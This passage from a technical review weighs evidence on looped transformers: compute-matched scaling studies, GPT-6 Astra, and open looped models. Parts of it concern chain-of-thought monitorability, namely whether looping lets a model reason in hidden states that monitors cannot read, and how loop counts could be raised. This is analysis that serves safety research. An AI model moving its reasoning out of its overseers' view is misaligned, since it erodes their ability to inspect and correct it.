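Ouro's training data could also explain part of its strength in mathematics. The last stage of its pretraining used more than 20 question-and-answer datasets, many with written solutions. *Closing the Loop* warns that comparisons between its own looped model and published ones are not controlled, because the models differ in data, tokenizers and later training, and the same warning applies to Ouro.

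### Looping and writing together

Neither paper shows that loops can replace written reasoning. Ouro's base models were tested on GSM8K and MATH-500 with prompts that ask for written steps, and the Thinking versions were trained on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code. With one loop, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking can still write a chain of thought, but it solves only 2% of AIME 2025. Its score of about 50% depends on both the additional loops and the written reasoning.

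On the hardest problems, an ordinary model that reasons in text often does better. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scores 64.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.3% on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-8B scores 73.0% and 66.7%. Ouro is about a point ahead on two other sets of competition problems. The tables don't report how many tokens each model wrote, so readers can't tell from them which model used less compute per answer.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* reports a much larger advantage for Ouro. After reinforcement learning that also rewarded its latent states, Ouro-2.6B solved 26.7% of AIME 2026 (eight problems), while Qwen3-4B solved 3.3% (one problem) after ordinary GRPO. The training methods differed, and Ouro used more compute per token. Zhu and colleagues measured 51.3% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, so something in the newer experiment, perhaps a short output limit, probably lowered Qwen's score.

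Zhu and colleagues also claim that looped reasoning is more faithful than written reasoning, meaning that it actually determines the answer. They asked models whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. A simple classifier could predict Qwen3-4B-Thinking's final answer almost perfectly from its internal state before it reasoned, whereas Ouro's answer after two loops matched its answer after four on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. But Ouro's early loops are unfinished computation for a single token, so changes in their answers are unsurprising. The 36% agreement is also below the 50% that coin flips would give, which suggests that the early answers are biased rather than steps in a gradual reasoning process. The experiment also doesn't show whether the text Ouro writes is any more faithful than Qwen's.

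## Looped and ordinary models trained with equal compute

The Huginn and Ouro comparisons matched stored parameters but not compute. Several studies from 2026 match compute, and their results depend on what else they match. Ordinary dense models perform better when looping leaves the model with fewer stored weights. Looped models perform better when their designers restore those weights as extra experts, and sometimes when model size is capped. Most of this work measures how well models predict text. Only two studies let the ordinary model use the same compute to write longer reasoning. In those studies, models that loop on every token mostly perform worse than the ordinary model, but one that loops only on selected tokens performs better.

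### What one more loop is worth

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 small models to isolate the effect of sharing weights. Every model applies 20 layers to each token. The ordinary models store 20 separate layers, while the looped ones store two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block that they repeat to make up the other 16. Models of the same width use nearly the same FLOPs per token in training and at inference, and their KV caches are the same size.

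The training budgets ran from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. One equation describes the loss *L* of every model, where loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token:

*L* = *E* + *A*(*N*once + *r*^φ *N*rec)^(−α) + *B* *D*^(−β).

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *N*once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, *N*rec is the number in the shared block, *r* is the number of loops and *D* is the number of training tokens. *A* and *B* set the size of the penalties for too few parameters and too little data, and α and β set how quickly those penalties shrink. With *r* = 1, the formula is the usual scaling law for ordinary models.

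The exponent φ measures how much repeated runs of a block add compared with separate blocks. Running a block four times would be worth as much as four separate blocks if φ were 1, and no more than running it once if φ were 0. The best fit is φ = 0.46 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.53), so a block that runs four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46), and one that runs eight times is worth about 2.6.

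| Loops | Layers in the shared block | Stored parameters at the same width | Extra loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 0.09–0.12 |

The extra loss is how much higher the best looped model's loss is than the best ordinary model's at each training budget. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a gap of 0.06 nats means about 6% higher perplexity. Loss falls slowly with compute, so even a small gap takes a lot of extra compute to close. The fitted constants imply that, at the largest budget, a model with four loops would need about 1.7 times the training compute to catch up, and one with eight loops about 2.5 times.

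The result is stable within the range tested. Fitting the smaller and larger budgets separately gives φ = 0.44 and 0.49, and adding models with 18 and 24 layer applications gives 0.47. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one pair of models with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment. The model with four loops was still 0.061 nats behind, with no sign of the gap closing at that size.

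### A 410-million-parameter model at the price of a billion

The paper's worked example starts from an ordinary 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters. A four-loop version of the same width stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers. It has 40% as many parameters, or about 410 million including the small component that feeds the opening layers' output into each loop.

Four of the eight stored layers run once and four run four times. As a share of the ordinary model's parameters, the law therefore credits the looped model with

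(4 + 4^0.46 × 4) / 20 ≈ (4 + 7.6) / 20 ≈ 0.58.

A looped model with 410 million stored parameters should reach the same loss as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens, so looping does make the stored parameters more useful. But the looped model applies 20 layers to every token, so training it takes as much compute as training the 1-billion-parameter model. The ordinary 580-million-parameter model gets the same loss with 58% of that compute.

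### Better loops and cheaper training

φ depends on how the loop works and how researchers train it. When Schwethelm and colleagues sent gradients back through only the later loops, as in Huginn's training, they could train on about 30% more tokens for the same FLOPs, and the loss fell. But φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38 on the budgets they reran. The models improved because they saw more data, while each loop became less useful.

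Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of information between loops and learn how to mix them, raised φ to 0.65. With this change, the two-loop model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. But the ordinary model did not get hyperconnections, which can also improve models without loops. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that adding them to both models would probably change the result.

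### Parcae: more loops or more data

A developer building a model for a phone may have a hard limit on stored weights, and must then choose between using training compute for more loops and using it for more data. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with a looped design that is easier to train than its predecessors.

In earlier designs, the state passed between loops can grow until training fails. Parcae prevents this by multiplying the old state by learned factors that are always below 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while an earlier looped design trained successfully only at the lowest, or at the lowest two with extra normalization. Prairie and colleagues tuned settings for the ordinary and earlier looped models, then reused them for Parcae, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain its advantage.

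With equal parameters and data, the 770-million-parameter Parcae scored 25.1 on Core, an average over a wide range of language tasks. An ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.4. But Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it applies layers about 3.3 times as often as an ordinary model of its size. It therefore uses more compute per token than the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

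The next comparison gives Core scores for a looped model and its unlooped version, with stored parameters and total training FLOPs held equal. The looped model is trained on fewer tokens.

| Stored parameters | Training FLOPs | Average loops | Looped | Unlooped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140M | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140M | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140M | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
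| 140M | 16 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140M | 64 × 10¹⁸ | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370M | 32 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370M | 64 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370M | 128 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Prairie and colleagues highlight gains of 1.2 to 2.0 points, but those gains come from the larger compute budgets. Across all nine rows, looping does better in four, worse in four and ties in one. It does best where the unlooped model has been trained on a lot of data. By the 6N rule, 64 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs are enough to train a 140-million-parameter model on about 76 billion tokens, or more than 500 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla scaling study found that about 20 tokens per parameter is best for ordinary dense models when the developer can also choose the model's size.

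Results in the same table support nostalgebraist's suggestion of building a bigger transformer. At 64 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the unlooped 370-million-parameter model scores 18.1 and the looped 140-million-parameter model scores 16.2. Looping was the better use of the last part of the budget only because the smaller model's size was fixed. Developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter mainly because small models take less compute to run. Ten loops give the 140-million-parameter model about four times as many layer applications per token, which removes much of that saving.

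Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, found a similar pattern in dense models of up to 1 billion parameters. Two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given loss with fewer training FLOPs than ordinary models trained on 160. But a version with twice as many separate layers had lower loss than the 300-million-parameter looped models at similar training FLOPs. They also found that looping the whole stack works best for a fixed number of parameters, while looping only the middle layers gives more improvement per FLOP.

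### Fixed storage makes inference more expensive

Models trained with equal FLOPs may need different amounts of resources to run. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated these amounts for an ordinary model with 1.1 billion parameters and for two ways of looping it eight times. They assumed 4,000-token texts and a chip with 80 GB of memory.

| Design | Layer applications | Weights | FLOPs per token | KV cache per text | Texts served at once |
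|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 2.55 GB | 3.1 billion | 0.71 GB | 105 |
| Eight loops, same effective depth | 20 | 0.98 GB | 3.3 billion | 0.71 GB | 108 |
| Eight loops, same stored parameters | 132 | 2.57 GB | 20.0 billion | 4.71 GB | 16 |

With stored parameters fixed, FLOPs per token and KV cache both rise more than sixfold. Both also rise in Parcae for the same reason, but more slowly because it loops only a third of its layers. In the middle row, storing 60% fewer weights lets the chip serve only three more texts, because the KV caches take up most of its memory. Saving weights matters more on a phone with one user than in a data center.

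### SMELT: three budgets at once

In the experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues, the looped models had fewer parameters than the ordinary models trained with equal compute. Their deficit could therefore come from having fewer parameters to store knowledge rather than from looping itself. *SMELT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of looping and parameter count by using mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Adding experts increases the stored parameters but barely changes the compute per token.

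In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. To offset the compute used by the extra six, the researchers narrow the vectors to 1,056 numbers. That also makes each expert smaller, so they raise the number of experts to 288. They adjust the attention heads to keep the KV cache about the same size. The looped model has 2.9% more FLOPs per token, 0.4% more parameters and a KV cache within 4% of the ordinary model's.

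The best evidence that looping itself helps comes from a smaller experiment on depth. With all three budgets matched, an ordinary 12-layer model had a loss of 1.9445, and an ordinary 18-layer model did worse at 1.9542. The looped model, with 12 stored layers and 18 layer applications, reached 1.9257. Making the ordinary model deeper and narrower therefore did not reproduce the gain. Two loops also beat three or four, since each additional loop requires a narrower model. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

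Looped and ordinary models were trained at four sizes, the largest with 54 billion non-embedding parameters. The table gives the training FLOPs that looping saves at the same loss, with 95% intervals. Its columns show roughly what share of the model is inactive for each token.

| Looped model's training FLOPs | 85% inactive | 95% inactive | 97% inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10.0% [1, 22] | 7.8% [3, 15] | 6.8% [4, 14] |
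| 10²¹ | 18.0% [8, 28] | 15.8% [10, 25] | 14.7% [8, 25] |
| 10²², extrapolated | 23.5% [8, 42] | 20.9% [0, 48] | 19.6% [0, 51] |

A saving of 6.8% to 18.0% is modest but useful, and it appears to grow with compute. The last row is much less certain because two of its three intervals extend down to zero. The looped models also did better on benchmarks, scoring higher on Core in 83 of 96 comparisons. These comparisons come from 16 pairs of training runs, each tested at six points, so they are not independent.

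SMELT stores as many weights as the ordinary model it is compared with, so it lacks the usual advantage of looping, which is storing fewer. It does reach lower loss with the same amount of computation. It may not save time, because repeated layers have to run one after another and the researchers did not match running time. They also used a private training set, which makes the result harder for others to check.

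### Which studies matched which budgets

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also surveyed what earlier studies held equal. The table below follows their classification and adds short verdicts. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared dense models on perplexity and reasoning. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) tested looping in dense and mixture-of-experts models. The survey also covers two other mixture-of-experts studies from 2026, LoopMoE and *Loop the Loopies!*.

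| Study | FLOPs per token | Stored parameters | KV cache | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | no | yes | no | better, with extra compute |
| Ouro | no | yes | no | better, with extra compute |
| *Parcae* | no | yes | no | better at large training budgets |
| Saunshi and colleagues | partly | no | no | worse perplexity, similar reasoning |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | yes | no | yes | worse |
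| *Sparse Layers* | yes | no | yes | worse than unlooped mixture-of-experts |
| LoopMoE | yes | yes | no | better |
| *Loop the Loopies!* | training time instead | no | no | better |
| *SMELT* | yes | yes | yes | better |

The classification is slightly unfair to Saunshi and colleagues. In their main comparison, the looped and ordinary models both apply 24 layers to each token, so they use the same FLOPs per token and should have KV caches of the same size.

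The two studies that match FLOPs per token and KV cache but give the looped model fewer stored parameters both find that looping raises the loss. In *SMELT* and LoopMoE, the looped model keeps the same number of stored parameters as the ordinary model and performs better. These results are consistent, since looping seems to help a little when the parameter count is equal, but not enough to make up for having fewer parameters.

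*Sparse Layers* also shows how the choice of baseline can mislead. Its looped mixture-of-experts model scaled better than an ordinary dense model, but an unlooped mixture-of-experts model scaled better still, so the experts were responsible for the gain. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) suggests that experts can also make loops more useful. The benefit of adding loops levels off, but at a higher level in models with more experts.

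### Worse perplexity, better reasoning

Perplexity may understate how well looped models reason. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with about 1 billion parameters, and looped models that stored 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers and repeated them to reach a depth of 24. All were trained on the same 250 billion tokens of text. The looped models had worse perplexity than the ordinary one, but on reasoning tests they came much closer to it and sometimes beat it.

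Their explanation is that recalling facts depends on the number of parameters, while many reasoning problems depend mainly on depth. Small experiments show the difference. The models had to add 32 three-digit numbers or solve synthetic arithmetic problems with several dependent steps, giving only the final answer.

| Model | Adding 32 numbers, % correct |
|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 100.0 |
| One layer, run 12 times | 99.6 |
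| One layer, run once | 0.0 |

On the synthetic arithmetic problems, one layer run eight times scored 73.2%, the same as eight separate layers, while one layer run once scored 24.5%. Loops can therefore replace separate layers when a task repeats the same operation. But none of the models could write a running total. A baseline that reasoned in writing might have solved the addition task with very little depth, so the experiment doesn't show whether looping or written reasoning needs less compute.

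The evidence from language models is less clear. Schwethelm and colleagues used some of the same reasoning tests and found no differences larger than the variation between training runs. They could fit separate values of φ for factual knowledge (0.58) and reading comprehension (0.71), both above the 0.46 for general text but below 1. Their models may have been too small to show an effect on reasoning. By the 6N rule, Saunshi and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model with about 70 times the largest compute budget in Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment.

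*SMELT* provides some evidence that looping helps reasoning in particular. Its looped models scored higher on benchmarks than their lower loss alone would predict, and at the largest model size this gap was widest on symbolic problems.

*Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests models that fill in masked words over several rounds. On GSM8K, a 14-layer model that loops two of its layers beat a 21-layer model by 2.7 points with eight loops and by 3.4 with 16. The models were comparable only in training FLOPs per step. The looped model used more compute to answer, with 28 layer applications at eight loops and 44 at 16, compared with 21 for the other model.

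### Rankings that change with scale

A small experiment can give the wrong ranking even when the compute budgets match. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a router decides how many times to apply the shared layers to each token. In the paper's compute-matched curves, this method did worse than the ordinary model at the smallest size but looked better at larger sizes. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) cites it as a case where recursion underperforms at the smallest scale.

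Sukthanker and Cameron found the reverse when they added loops to pretrained models. Looping helped Qwen3.5 at 0.8 billion parameters but not at 4 or 9 billion. The two results are compatible, because a model that loops from the start has far more training in which to adapt. Together they show that it is risky to extrapolate from one model size to larger or smaller ones. Extrapolating from one training budget is similarly risky, since *Parcae* found that looped models did worse than ordinary ones at the smallest budgets and better at the largest.

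### Giving the ordinary model more time to write

Schwethelm, Prairie, Saunshi, Wang, Zhang and their colleagues compare looped models with ordinary, unlooped ones. They give the ordinary model more layers, parameters or training data, but never let it spend the same compute on extra written reasoning. A win for the looped model in these studies therefore cannot show that looping is a better way to reason than writing.

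Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned looped and unlooped copies of each model on the same examples of written reasoning. Repeating 6 of 24 layers makes each token take (24 + 6)/24 = 1.25 times as many FLOPs, so the unlooped copy can write more tokens with the same FLOPs. They tested the unlooped copy at four length limits. From the tests that used no more FLOPs than the looped model, they took the best result and compared it with the looped model's.

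Small models often reached the length limit before giving an answer. Stopping the reasoning shortly before the limit and asking for the answer raised the unlooped 0.8-billion-parameter model's score from 44% to 54%. The looped model scored 48% without this rule, so applying it to only one of the models would have determined which scored higher. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, in per cent.

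| Model | Best unlooped result at no greater cost | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 45.1 | 48.0 |
| 0.8B, both with the stopping rule | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| 4B, both with the stopping rule | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| 9B, both with the stopping rule | 90.2 | 90.2 |

At 0.8 billion parameters, the looped model still outperforms the stronger baseline, and training both models on three times as much data increases its lead to about 4 points. At 4 and 9 billion, looping gives no advantage. The 4-billion model gained nothing from looping even on AIME, where the unlooped 9-billion model scored about 12 points higher, so easy benchmarks don't explain the result. In one 9-billion run, letting the unlooped model write 25% more tokens raised its average over five benchmarks to 70.5%, compared with 66.3% for the looped model. The longer answers took 16% more compute than looping, so this comparison is only approximately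 matched.

Most of these models were trained with loops on at most half a billion tokens, whereas Ouro was trained with them on 7.7 trillion. The results are therefore good evidence against adding a simple loop late in training, but weak evidence about models designed to loop from the beginning.

Choosing which tokens to loop may work better. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained from Qwen3-1.7B: an ordinary version, looped versions modeled on Ouro and Huginn, and the paper's own design, TaH2. All of them write out their reasoning. The paper varies the length limit and measures average accuracy on three years of AIME problems against the FLOPs used to generate text.

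For each doubling of compute, the ordinary model gained 1.8 points and the Ouro and Huginn versions gained 2.1 to 2.3. But the looped versions were less accurate than the ordinary model at equal compute throughout the range where the curves overlap. One reason is that they looped every token, even though the second pass in the Ouro version barely changed the prediction for about half the tokens and made it worse for another fifth.

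TaH2 has a small network that decides after each pass whether the token needs another pass. During training, this network learns from whether another pass would improve the prediction. With at most two passes, TaH2 uses 1.21 times the FLOPs per token of the ordinary model. It gained 2.7 points per doubling of compute and finished about 3.4 points above the ordinary model's best score at equal inference FLOPs. This is the strongest result so far against a baseline that can use its compute to generate more text. You, Fu and colleagues also report gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

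The models were matched only on inference compute. Both were trained on the same data, so TaH2 used more training compute, and You, Fu and colleagues did not apply the stopping rule that changed the 0.8-billion-parameter comparison so much. The ordinary model's accuracy had also levelled off, so writing longer answers was no longer a good use of its compute, though sampling several answers or running a larger model might have been.

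TaH2 is also relevant to nostalgebraist's question of whether latent and written reasoning are substitutes or complements. Its advantage grows as it writes more, which suggests that looping makes written reasoning more productive. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports a similar interaction on programming tasks, where the gain from combining a loop with written reasoning exceeds the sum of their separate gains. But the version that reasons in text also uses compute to generate the extra tokens, so although the result shows that the two methods work well together, it doesn't show which is the better use of additional compute.

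## GPT-6 Astra and other looped models that still write out their reasoning

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth (looping). If that is right, one of the strongest models in the world now uses looping. But Astra also writes out its reasoning, and OpenAI has published no comparison with an unlooped version, so Astra's success does not show what looping contributed. Smaller open models provide better evidence, and in them looping mostly works together with written reasoning instead of replacing it.

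### What OpenAI has confirmed

According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), The Information relied on one unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Arike writes in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) that The Information described the method as similar to Huginn's and reported that OpenAI was limiting the method's use to keep the written reasoning legible.

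Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra loops, but an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would fit his statement equally well. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to the same statement. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, presents the looping as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it. Their remark would confirm the looping, but Kahn only paraphrases it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, thinks Astra probably loops but still calls it a rumor.

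Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that Pachocki's figure refers to effective depth, which counts a repeated layer every time it runs. Arike guesses from Pachocki's statement that Astra loops three or four times. If that is right, Astra is very different from Coconut, because it can compute only somewhat more between written tokens and still has to write to carry out a long calculation. But Pachocki's statement covers only how OpenAI runs Astra now. Arike quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that the model could have a setting for the number of loops, which OpenAI might later increase.

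Kahn also writes that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Those figures may be true of stored parameters, but *SMELT*, which matched compute, parameters and cache, found a saving of only 7% to 18%.

### Why Astra's scores are weak evidence for looping

To measure what looping adds, OpenAI would have to train a second Astra without loops, using the same data and compute, and publish both sets of scores. It has not done so. The available comparison is with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which differs from Astra in more than architecture.

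Raschka attributes Astra's gains mainly to better training recipes and data. This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but some of the gains have an obvious explanation other than looping. Astra improved especially at operating ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI reportedly bought tens of thousands of Macs for its models to practice on during reinforcement learning. The two models may also differ in size, which OpenAI does not disclose.

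Even with the same weights, a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its earlier reasoning between requests. Raschka lists the higher figure next to 7.8% for Sol. If Sol used the standard software, about two fifths of that gap would come from the change of software.

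### Larger models also write less

At a given accuracy, Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol, though it doesn't write fewer at every effort setting. This could be a sign that some of Astra's reasoning has moved into loops, but Raschka argues that the difference needs no special explanation, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol's smaller sibling, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people conclude from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden.

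The argument depends on Sol and Luna being ordinary transformers, which OpenAI has not confirmed either. Still, training alone can shorten reasoning, as reinforcement learning probably did in the TYLER experiments.

Running a model for more loops also does not necessarily make it write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) ran the Ouro models at several loop counts and found that they wrote about the same number of tokens on most tasks. This is weak evidence about Astra, because Ouro learned to write out its reasoning from a fixed set of examples, and that training may never have favored shorter reasoning.

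### Astra without written reasoning

Astra's results when it must answer immediately are harder to explain away. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions, most of which require several facts in sequence, and told Astra and Sol to give the answer as their first token. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

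In one set of questions, each question adds a step to the one before. The shortest asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one Belgrade's international airport is named after. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description of the city, which the model has to identify first.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra, % correct | Sol, % correct |
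|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

The decline suggests that Astra actually follows much of the chain and runs out of capacity as the chain gets longer. The last figure, 4 correct answers out of 20, may be little better than guessing, since most surnames have between four and ten letters. Subramani chose these questions as especially instructive and calls the study unsystematic.

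*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result from a larger test, which compared Astra with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 37 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics and GPT-5.5 scored 39%. The scores were 100% and 44% on a set of causal-reasoning questions, and 55% and 1% on short-answer versions of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The difference was much smaller on Sudoku, where Astra scored 31% and GPT-5.5 scored 25%. On average, Astra scored 19.5 points higher.

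*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon, the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is very rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it fails. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This cut the estimate on short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, instead of adding imaginary ones, cut it to about 9 minutes. The individual benchmark scores are better evidence than any of these horizons.

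### What these tests leave uncontrolled

Subramani suggests that looping could explain Astra's lead. A second pass gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers, and a hidden state can carry more information back to those layers than a single written token. The hypothesis is reasonable, but neither test isolates the effect of looping, because the models differ in training data and probably in size. The larger test also used a stricter prompt for Astra than for GPT-5.5.

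Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks progress in pretraining. Astra's lead could therefore come from better pretraining in general, though a looped architecture could be part of what made the pretraining better.

Extra input tokens, as well as depth, help Astra answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition-maths question raised accuracy by about 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, and the model can read them all in parallel. They work much like pause tokens, so some of the improvement comes from having more positions to compute in.

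Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open model Inkling 2 Mini in November, ran a cleaner experiment on looping. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) that the company tested a research version of the model with an adjustable number of passes. Going from one pass to three raised its time horizon without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. The extra passes also made its written reasoning shorter, though the developers judged it still readable. On a test of sequential logic, accuracy kept improving up to ten passes, although the model had trained with at most five.

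Only the number of passes changed, so looping must have caused these differences. But they may overstate a looped model's advantage over an ordinary one, because a network trained to loop can be unusually weak when it stops after one pass, as Huginn was.

The result also gives a rough idea of how much looping could explain in Astra. If the research version has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini, three passes double the number of layer applications and multiply the horizon by 37/16, or 2.3. The same factor would take GPT-5.5 from 3 minutes to about 7, well short of the 15 to 40 estimated for Astra. Arike cites another estimate, from ordinary open models, that the horizon doubles whenever the number of layers grows 1.3 times. Under that rule, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by

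2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2,

which gives about 19 minutes. Arike warns that those experiments had several confounders and expects loops to help less than separate layers. So extra depth could account for a small part of Astra's lead or for nearly all of it. And since Pachocki compared Astra only with GPT-4, outsiders do not even know whether it is deeper than GPT-5.5.

### Open models with few loops

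The developers of open looped models have settled on modest amounts of looping. The table uses the layer counts that Raschka gives.

| Model | Separate layers | What repeats | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | all layers, twice | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 12 layers, three times | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 28 layers, twice | 106 |

Nanbeige4.2 comes from a laboratory at Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that two passes gave the best trade-off, because more passes added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. With two passes, the model kept about 75% of a standard transformer's "token efficiency", which the paper doesn't define. The term can't mean tokens processed per FLOP, because running every layer twice nearly halves that.

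Nanbeige4.2 scores much higher than its predecessor, Nanbeige4-3B, but the laboratory also changed the training data. It trained the new model on 28 trillion tokens, with more mathematics, code and synthetic questions, and published no scores for an unlooped model trained on the same mixture. The score on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, rose from 47.6% to 63.8%. In earlier experiments, looping improved reasoning more than recall of facts, so the data probably accounts for much of that rise.

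Looping can also slow a model down and increase its memory use. On the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked why it was much slower and needed much more memory than the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B. The developers replied that they aim for the best quality at a fixed number of parameters, and that looping with separate caches for each pass slows generation. They had tried sharing the cache between passes, which halved its size but lost some of the improvement.

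GLM-5.4, a looped model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 750 billion parameters, so looping is no longer confined to small models. According to iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute, so it added the loop to a finished model, GLM-5. In a controlled comparison at 30 billion parameters, adding a loop this way gave a noticeable improvement for about 10% more total training compute. Z.ai also says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it released the model without full benchmark tables.

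The Nanbeige team found that looping from the start works significantly better than adding loops later. This is compatible with Z.ai's seemingly opposite conclusion, because the Nanbeige team compared two kinds of looped model with each other, while Z.ai compared looped models with ordinary ones. Z.ai's result for training from scratch agrees with the compute-matched studies of dense models. Its success with a late conversion is more surprising, since Sukthanker and Cameron gained nothing from one at 4 and 9 billion parameters, but Z.ai presumably had a far larger training budget.

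All of these models still write out their reasoning. The Nanbeige team trained its model on long written solutions and then used reinforcement learning to balance their length against accuracy. Z.ai lists overlong reasoning and self-checking among the weaknesses of GLM-5.4.

### LoopCoder-v2: one extra loop

*LoopCoder-v2* has the control that Nanbeige4.2 lacks. Jian Yang, Shawn Guo and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter programming models on the same 18 trillion tokens, with the same instruction tuning. The first model runs its layers once, the second twice, the third three times and the fourth four times. The table shows percentage scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, along with an average over ten benchmarks.

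| Passes through the layers | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 35.4 | 64.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 34.3 |

One extra loop raises the score on SWE-bench Verified by 21 points, and a second lowers it by more than that. However, the models being compared are matched on parameter count and training data but not on compute. Two passes use nearly twice the FLOPs per token, enough for an ordinary model with roughly 14 billion parameters, which the team did not train.

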